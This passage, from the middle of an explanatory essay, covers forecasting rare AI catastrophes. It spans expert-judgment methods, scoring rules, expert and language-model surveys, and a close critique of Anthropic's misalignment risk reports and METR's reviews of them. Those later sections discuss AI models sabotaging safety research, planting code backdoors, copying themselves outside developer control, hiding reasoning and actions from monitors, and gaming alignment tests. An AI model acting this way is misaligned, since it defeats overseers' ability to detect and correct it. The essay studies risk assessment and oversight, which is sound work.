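I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by luck. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates the score by comparing 2N × I to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

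Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, so four answers fall outside the 90 percent ranges instead of the expected two. This expert scores 0.62. Another expert, whose ranges are too narrow, has counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 and scores 0.006, about a hundred times lower.

Very wide ranges are of little use, so Cooke adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions. Calibration scores usually vary much more between experts than information scores do, so they largely determine the weights, and one or two experts often get most of the total weight.

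Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, checked the method on 33 professional studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and test the result. Because this test favors performance weights, Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80 percent of the seed questions and tested the result on the rest. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would happen about once in a thousand times.

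The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. That may be a good trade for estimating a typical cost, but it is less attractive for a rare disaster, because a range that is too narrow can exclude it.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, earlier found no clear advantage on held-out questions in a smaller set of studies. The weights are also noisy. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any calibration score between 0 and 1, so if two such experts take the test, one will score at least nine times as high as the other by luck alone about one time in nine.

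For rare harms, the larger problem is that seed questions test experts' 5th and 95th percentiles. An expert can do well on all 20 questions and still not know whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### Scoring a small probability

Analysts usually score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score used here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and both are "proper", meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

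If the true chance is q and the forecast is f, the expected extra penalty is

Brier: (f − q)²

log: q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

The table shows both penalties when the true chance is 1 percent.

| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

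The first three forecasts get nearly the same Brier score, though they have very different implications for safety. Forecasting 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent adds less to the expected Brier penalty than forecasting 49 percent when the true probability is 50 percent. Under the log score, the first error adds about 70 times as much as the second. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a test of forecasting by language models, therefore uses the Brier penalty for ordinary questions and a log penalty for rare events.

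The choice of scoring rule also matters when developers train forecasting models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models with five proper scoring rules. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the model trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error.

A better scoring rule cannot make up for having too few outcomes. Suppose one forecaster says 1 percent on every question and another says 0.1 percent. Each time the event fails to happen, the second forecaster scores 0.009 higher than the first on the log score. Each time it happens, the second scores 2.3 lower, which cancels the gain from about 254 questions. Over a few dozen questions, the forecaster who says 0.1 percent will probably score higher even if 1 percent is right.

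Forecasts of 1 percent can be judged too high only after about 300 such questions have resolved with no events, and forecasts of 0.1 percent only after about 3,000, by the rule of three. Forecasting the same disaster every week for a year does not help, because all 52 forecasts share one outcome.

Parulekar and Liu could score estimates for tiny models against known probabilities. A forecast of a disaster in 2027 can't be scored this way, because the year will happen only once and a single outcome can't establish how likely the disaster was.

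### Two surveys that seem to conflict

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes over five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Their figure for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, was 21.5 percent.

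| | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | Over 1 million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or harm of comparable scale to rights, democracy or privacy |
| Asked | May to June 2026 | September to November 2025 |
| Experts | A panel of 339 at its launch | 272 in total, 34 to 163 per risk |
| Summary | Median | Mean |
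| Chance by 2030 | 0.3% for all AI | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |

The definitions account for much of the gap. Ten percent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so the institute's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher than the other survey's. The other survey also counts disasters that kill nobody. In its list of severity levels, published by MIT FutureTech, "catastrophic" includes a total surveillance state and global democratic collapse. Experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached.

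In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens by 2050. If so, the chance by 2031 is roughly 16 percent (0.62 × 0.25), compared with the 0.3 percent the same panel gave for a more severe harm.

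The two surveys still disagree somewhat, because the 16 percent covers every kind of AI-driven event, including those that kill only 50 people, while the other survey's experts gave 21.5 percent to a single category with a far higher threshold for deaths. The chance of at least one catastrophe across all 24 categories must be at least as high as the chance of one in the most likely category. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and the experts were never asked for the joint probability.

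### Who answered, and how the answers became one number

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, LEAP, as carefully chosen from industry, academia and policy. Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through invitations, referrals and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 invitations they tracked, 163 led to a completed survey. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer, and each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, which may worry them more than other risks do.

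An earlier tournament shows how much the choice of respondents can affect a forecast. In 2022, the institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Hadshar reports that the experts' median probability for an AI catastrophe by 2030, under a similar 10-percent-of-humanity definition, was 0.35 percent, while the superforecasters' was 0.01 percent.

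*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The result is very weak evidence about whether 0.35 or 0.01 percent was nearer the truth, because there were so few questions and none was about a global disaster.

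The surveys also differ in how they summarize answers. When most people give small probabilities and a few give large ones, the mean is much higher than the median. Suppose 60 of 100 experts say 1 percent, 25 say 10 percent and 15 say 60 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is 12 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzes an earlier survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

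The mean and the median are both valid summaries of expert forecasts. If a regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the appropriate probability to use in a decision, because it gives weight to the possibility that the pessimists are right. The median better describes a typical expert and barely moves when a few people give extreme answers. A survey that reports only one of them doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

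Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and may revise their own over several rounds. This can correct misunderstandings, but unlike Cooke's model, it does not test anyone's accuracy. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as summaries of belief and say that the experts may be less well calibrated than practiced forecasters.

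The survey also does not separate total risk from the risk that AI adds. A commenter on the forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* wonders whether the probabilities would be much lower if AI did not exist, since AI is becoming part of almost everything. An expert who expects inequality to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 may give a high number whether or not AI is the reason.

### Dividing 100 points among five levels

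For each risk, the Delphi experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. This let them express uncertainty, but the list of levels may have influenced their answers.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found in five studies that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among whatever categories the question lists, a bias psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an equal split and then adjust too little. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but even leading decision analysts showed it.

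A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. If an expert gives weight w to an equal split among n categories and the rest to their real belief b, the stated probability is

w/n + (1 − w)b.

With five levels, an equal split gives each level 20 percent. An expert who believes that catastrophe has a 1 percent chance would state 2.9 percent if w, the weight on the equal split, is 0.1, 5.75 percent if w is 0.25, and 10.5 percent if w is 0.5. A modest bias can therefore make a small probability several times larger. Averaging the experts' answers does not remove the bias, because it pushes all the low estimates up.

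Partition dependence probably doesn't explain the whole result. A pull towards 20 percent cannot raise an average above 20 percent, yet the averages were 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. At least some experts must have believed the probabilities were high. A yes-or-no question also has an equal split, at 50 percent, so partition dependence alone does not predict higher answers to a five-level question. Perhaps people don't start from 50 percent when asked a yes-or-no question about a global disaster, but tend to put something in every box when they see five on a screen.

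Researchers could test whether the form affects the answers by giving half the experts a version that merges the three mildest levels into one. An expert who divided probability equally among the levels would then give "catastrophic" 33 percent instead of 20. If the average answer for "catastrophic" were also higher in that group, the difference would show how sensitive the published numbers are to the form.

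Other features of a question can matter even more. In one survey, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5 percent with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds and gave different example probabilities. The Delphi scale also has a gap between severe financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose a level that excluded it.

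### AIRO: asking language models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of disaster forecasts made by language models. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, taking at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

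The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system that runs weekly. Each of four models searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline number is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

| AI-caused global catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May to June 2026 |
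|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not reported |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The two sets of forecasts are close for 2030, but for 2050 the models' forecasts are about three times as high. The models' forecasts also differ from one another. For 2050, Opus 5's is 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra's is 7.5 percent.

Language models can answer hundreds of questions, and anyone can repeat the procedure when a new model appears. But four models from two companies shouldn't be counted as four independent experts, because they have probably learned from much of the same text, and their searches may lead them to the same earlier surveys, including the institute's own. Kauk asked 241 language models about existential risk from AI and got a median of 10 percent, with 90 percent of the models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The AI researchers' answers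 varied five times as much. 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments, so agreement among models is weak evidence that the number is right.

### How good are the models at forecasting?

The Forecasting Research Institute's main evidence of accuracy is ForecastBench, its benchmark of real-world questions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the scores of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones and combines several models' answers.

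The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

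For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than this price and that, after allowing for the number tested, none beat it. Copying the price would therefore have been a good strategy, but the chance that a particular AI system causes a death rarely has a market price.

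A separate contest with live human competitors gives similar results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best AI systems are therefore about as good as very good human forecasters on ordinary questions. AIRO uses general-purpose models, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. Alexander also notes that forecasters still need to learn how far AI's success carries over to less traditional questions.

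### Does that accuracy extend to rare events?

ForecastBench cannot settle how well forecasters judge rare events, because it ranks them by a version of the Brier score, which barely distinguishes a forecast of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. Lee and colleagues avoided the shortage of real disasters by using simulated worlds. They ran a simulated city to a chosen date, gave 24 language models a written report on it, and asked them about later events such as plane crashes and fires. They then restarted the city 1,000 times from that date with different random numbers. If an event happened in 15 of the 1,000 runs, its true probability was about 1.5 percent.

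Every model overestimated how likely the rare events were. In the city, the true probabilities averaged 1.5 percent, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. In a strategy game, the rare events had an average probability of 2 percent, and the models gave 13 to 34 percent. More capable models overestimated less in the city, but none did better there than a constant forecast of 5 percent. That comparison is a little unfair, because choosing 5 percent requires knowing that all the questions were about rare events. A fairer baseline is the average rate in other cities, which eight of the 24 models failed to beat.

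Some overestimation was unavoidable because the models saw only a report, not the full state of the simulation, and could not always tell a 1 percent event from a 10 percent one. A sensible forecaster would give both a probability in between, and so would overestimate the events that researchers later selected for being rare. Lee and colleagues also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting and without web access, so AIRO's models may do better.

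AIRO's numbers are not necessarily too high by the same factor. Its models gave a probability of 0.01 percent for a catastrophe within 12 months, so they can produce very small probabilities. Models can also forecast amounts that are too low. In the strategy game, actual values at the longest horizon exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56 percent of the time, when the rate should have been at most 25 percent. For historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead, the rate was 82 percent. A model could therefore overestimate the chance of a named disaster and still underestimate how large total losses might become.

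AIRO's headline forecast cannot be checked directly any time soon. By the same reasoning as for the 1 percent forecast, it would take about 30,000 independent years without a catastrophe to count against a yearly probability of 0.01 percent. AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, and LEAP's experts forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI each year. Those forecasts can be checked sooner, but they test skill at much higher probabilities.

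### From all AI to one system

A forecast about all AI sets an upper limit for any one system, for the same harm and period. If the chance that at least one AI system causes a global catastrophe by 2030 is 0.3 percent, the chance that a particular chatbot does so is at most 0.3 percent. The forecast sets no limit on the chance of smaller harms, such as a single death.

Dividing the total among systems requires information that the surveys did not collect. One little-used system with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards could account for nearly all of the risk, so a developer with 20 percent of the world's AI use cannot assume that it accounts for 20 percent of the risk, or 0.06 percent. Much of the risk may also come from systems that do not exist yet. Of AIRO's 0.47 percent by 2030, only about 0.01 percentage points fall in the first 12 months.

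A forecast that depends on specific abilities comes closer to estimating the risk from a single system. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A developer can test whether its model has that ability.

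Even then, the extra 1.2 percentage points are the added risk in a world where language models have these abilities, not the effect of releasing one model. The first model with these abilities might add most of the risk and the tenth almost none, although both would get the same test result. The forecast may also include the effects of other changes that experts expect in such a world, such as cheaper laboratory equipment or better defenses.

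Assessors could instead ask for two forecasts about a named system, one if the company releases it and one if it doesn't. Only one can be checked, because the company will either release the system or not. Simulations can produce both outcomes, and Lee and colleagues used the strategy game to test a simpler skill, revising a forecast after learning a new fact. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, but they often misjudged how far to move them. None beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the average rate from other games. AIRO's models raised their forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42 when they assumed faster progress in AI capabilities. An increase is plausible, but the simulation results give little reason to trust its size.

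## How AI developers grade the risk of their own models

The developer of an AI model has evidence that outside forecasters lack, such as training data, internal tests and records of how its staff use the model. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published overall judgments of risk that draw on this evidence. It gives risk grades such as "low" or "very low" and supports them with long written arguments.

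### Four documents, four grades

The grades in the table below concern harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as distorting safety research, hiding back doors in code or copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Anthropic first called this risk sabotage and later misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed it mainly for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* followed in February 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* in April and its second *Risk Report* in August.

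| Date | Main models | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

Anthropic changed what it was grading over the course of these four assessments. In February, the risk included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April, Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes", which lowers the risk, and replaced "catastrophic outcomes" with "significantly harmful outcomes", which raises it. It also dropped two of February's eight pathways to harm (sabotage inside other AI companies and sabotage inside governments) because few outside customers could use Mythos Preview. Both pathways returned in August. Readers therefore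 can't tell how much of a change in the grade comes from the models and how much from the definition.

The February report also graded three other risks. It graded automated research "Very low", help with known chemical and biological weapons "Very low but not negligible", and help with novel ones "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just after the table of grades, Anthropic summarized the risks as "low for each of our priority threat models", although it had graded three of the four "very low". Six months later, news outlets reported on the difference between "low" and "very low".

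### What the words leave open

Some official bodies tie likelihood words to percentages, but Anthropic's summary tables for February and April give no probability, exposure or time span for any grade. Mowshowitz, who went through the August report claim by claim, saw no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium" and called the conclusion "kind of vibey". The April grade implies that the risk can rise and still be "very low", so the label covers a range, and nobody outside the company knows how wide it is.

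The February and April documents give a number for severity. Anthropic is most concerned about actions that could greatly increase the likelihood of a later disaster, and its example is an increase of at least 50 percent in the chance of a global catastrophe. If that chance starts at 1 percent, a 50 percent increase adds half a percentage point. "Very low" could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance that the models take such an action, in which case they add 5 in a million to the chance of catastrophe. It could also mean a 1 in 50 chance, in which case they add 1 in 10,000, which is 20 times as much.

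The grades don't always describe a single system. Anthropic says its February report assesses the company's activities as a whole. For each risk, Anthropic considers both how much its models add to the danger from other developers' systems and how large the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices. One overall grade cannot express both the added risk and the total risk in that scenario.

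### How the August argument works

In April, Anthropic divided the risk into the chance that Mythos Preview would attempt a harmful action and the chance that the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. If each were 1 percent, the chance of harm would be 1 in 10,000. But Anthropic used its tests of the model's ability to act covertly as evidence for both. If those tests underestimated that ability, both estimates would be too low, and their product would be off by a larger factor than either.

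The August report adds up three types of misalignment instead. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type,

expected harm = chance it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated.

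This formula resembles the earlier split of expected loss into failure, harm and severity. Mowshowitz accepts it as true by definition but doubts that it helps, since nobody knows how to measure the terms.

Anthropic uses numbered claims to assess the risk from three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment has already occurred, so the argument depends on Claim 2, that its expected harm is low, and Claim 5, that catastrophic harm from it is "likely to be mitigated". Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that remains unknown is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is only that, if it did exist, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Claim 4 is that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is "low", and Claim 5 also applies to catastrophic harm from this kind.

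The claims are made in words rather than numbers, so the figures in the next table are invented. They measure harm on a scale where 10,000 is the worst catastrophe.

| Type of misalignment | Chance it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share unmitigated | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 1,000 | 50% | 5 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 20% | 10 | 10% | 0.2 |
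| Total | | | | 5.3 |

Unknown pervasive misalignment is the least likely type here, but it accounts for 94 percent of the expected harm, so the conclusion depends mostly on Claim 3. If the probability of this type were 3 percent instead of 1 percent, the total expected harm would nearly triple.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four narrower claims. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each lead it to call severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and its review of the current models' training each lead it to call such misalignment "somewhat unlikely". None of the four claims reaches "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each "unlikely" finding alone would lower the chance to 10 percent and each "somewhat unlikely" finding to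 30 percent. Together, the four findings would lower it to about 0.2 percent if they are independent, but only to 10 percent if they all repeat the same evidence.

Claims 7 and 8 deal with what the formula leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are a sufficient list, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 because a developer that has studied eight dangers will have better defenses against those eight than against a danger it did not foresee, so success with the listed dangers is weak evidence about the rest. It would be stronger evidence if the developer had built its defenses before seeing the list. Mowshowitz also objects that the list concerns intended harm, whereas much of the damage in recent incidents at OpenAI was a side effect of models pursuing other aims.

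### If models can hide what they do

Claim 1, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", is not a term in the formula, but most of the other claims depend on it. Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to undermine the checks its developer relies on. For example, Anthropic has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, but this counts as evidence only if those models could not have hidden it.

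The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests. Models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping incriminating facts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when it mattered. A model that was good at all of these might also hide its ability during the tests. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

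If the models could hide their behavior well, a lack of warning signs would no longer be reassuring, so the invented figure for the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment might rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. If none of the harm were mitigated either, the three types would contribute 1, 100 and 2, and the total would be 103 instead of 5.3.

Even a small doubt about Claim 1 matters. With a 5 percent chance that it is false, the expected harm is

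0.95 × 5.3 + 0.05 × 103 = 10.2,

or nearly twice the figure for someone who is certain of it. Several terms rise together because they depend on the same assumption, just as two safeguards can fail together when they run on the same model.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Mowshowitz reports that this review raised a real concern that training may have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests. But a review by Claude cannot provide much reassurance that Claude is not hiding something.

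### From "very low" to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of recent cybersecurity incidents, and that the company considered the most serious risks "still low" but not as low as before. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic explained that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain of them. The higher rating therefore did not necessarily mean that the models had become more dangerous.

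Mowshowitz replies that the claims never supported "very low". Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. This is right if "low" means the same thing in Claim 8 as in the overall grade. Claims 2 and 4 also use "low", but the formula then multiplies by the share of harm left unmitigated, which could bring the result down to "very low", and no such step follows Claim 8. Mowshowitz would accept a grade of at least "low" and leans towards "medium".

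The incidents may also bear on more than Anthropic's certainty. When a model breaks into a real company's systems and nobody notices for months, as in the cases counted earlier, that is direct evidence of how models behave and how much their developer detects, so it should change the estimates of the terms too.

Raising a grade because of doubt is reasonable, as the earlier calculation of argument failure showed, but the combined grade does not show how much of it reflects measured risk and how much reflects doubt about the developer's argument. Suppose long testing has shown that one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm. For another model, the developer's argument gives a chance of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong and a 10 percent chance of the harm if it is. The second model's total risk is also about 1 in 1,000. The first model needs better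 safeguards, while the second may only need more evidence, which could change its grade a great deal.

Anthropic could have graded likelihood and evidential confidence separately in August, as it did in February when it rated novel weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and then explained that it would act as if the risk were "low". A single label does have advantages. Someone deciding about a release needs one verdict, and a company that reported "very low, with increased uncertainty" could expect headlines that repeat only "very low".

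Mowshowitz notes that the August report also retroactively changed a February risk grade from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the same change, alongside a disclosure that contractors had used models without bioweapon filters for eleven months. Because the August report covers events up to July 15, that use must have begun by August 2025, about six months before Anthropic published the February grades, which could reflect only what the company had noticed by then.

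### What METR's reviews found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these documents. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accompanied the pilot report, as did a review by an internal Anthropic team. Bowman and colleagues report that both reviewers endorsed the grade but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic issued a separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the report's grade but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the weeks Opus 4.6 had already been in use without an incident. That record is weak evidence against the kind of sabotage the report grades, which may stay hidden or wait for a rare opportunity.

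METR's most critical review, from May 2026, concerned the section on automated research in the February *Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and all the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

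Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the results were nearly worthless as evidence of the overall risk, because the survey had few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that could influence the replies. METR's own research had also found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. The sample size alone limits what such a survey can show. If 15 employees all said that the model could not replace a colleague, for instance, as many as 18 percent of all staff could still disagree, by the exact formula behind the rule of three.

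METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but METR argued that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before that.

METR accepted the grade because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field. The grade was therefore probably correct, but Anthropic had not shown this when it published the grade. An assessor who checks grades only against later events would miss that gap, and a developer that happens to reach a correct grade through weak arguments may get the next one wrong.

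In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the same topic in the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold at twice the pace of AI progress before AI began to speed it up, and believed its models had not reached it.

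The disagreement about the threshold matters more in practice than the agreement about the grade. Anthropic's policy lists protections that the company plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold, such as keeping and analyzing logs of all critical development work. No comparable list depends on whether the risk is graded "low" or "very low". The threshold is also easier to dispute, because people can measure the pace of progress and argue about whether it has doubled.

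### What readers could not check

Anthropic removes some text from the public versions of its reports. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that could help people misuse its models or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers saw the removed passages and commented on whether removing them was appropriate. Readers of the pilot therefore at least knew that an outside organization had seen the evidence withheld from them.

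Developers can also leave out evidence without marking a redaction, so a reader who looks only for redactions may underestimate how much of the argument is private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February section relied substantially on information that Anthropic had not published. METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

The largest gap is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because faster progress is the risk under review. In response, METR published a table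 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was not clear-cut. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers who can't see the redacted material can't check it for errors, or find out whether their own starting beliefs might have led them to a different conclusion.

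Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which could, for example, let a regulator see more than the public. A second reviewer with full access would also help, because readers could at least learn whether two organizations interpret the same private evidence the same way.

### Whether METR is independent enough

METR reviewed the section in which the risk grade rose to "low", but the terms of its work give reason to doubt its independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

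METR had even less freedom in a September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR was not paid under this agreement, which removes one motive for leniency, but it has another because it can do this work only if developers keep giving it access. A METR employee has also tested Anthropic's monitoring for weaknesses, so METR helps improve safeguards it later has to judge.

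METR answers these doubts mainly by disclosing the terms of its review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and that its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. This is reassuring about the published review, but the larger problem with a veto remains, because the public may never learn about a review that a company blocks.

The terms have since improved. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

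METR's agreement with a grade would be uninformative if METR accepted any grade it was given. Its record is the best evidence that it does not. METR agreed with the overall grade for the pilot, for Opus 4.6 and in both reviews of automated research. But it also said publicly that one of those grades lacked adequate support and that another set of models may have crossed a threshold that Anthropic thought they had not crossed.

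One remedy is to have someone other than the company's management choose the reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request an external review of the risk report. It did not do so in August, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term for their pilot because they thought it might imply that Anthropic had reduced the risk to a level fixed in advance, when they meant only to describe the existing level. Describing only the existing level makes a risk report easier to write honestly, because its writers don't have to reach a particular conclusion. But it also means that the report cannot fail, because the grade goes up if the evidence gets worse and nothing in the document determines which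 grade would be too high.

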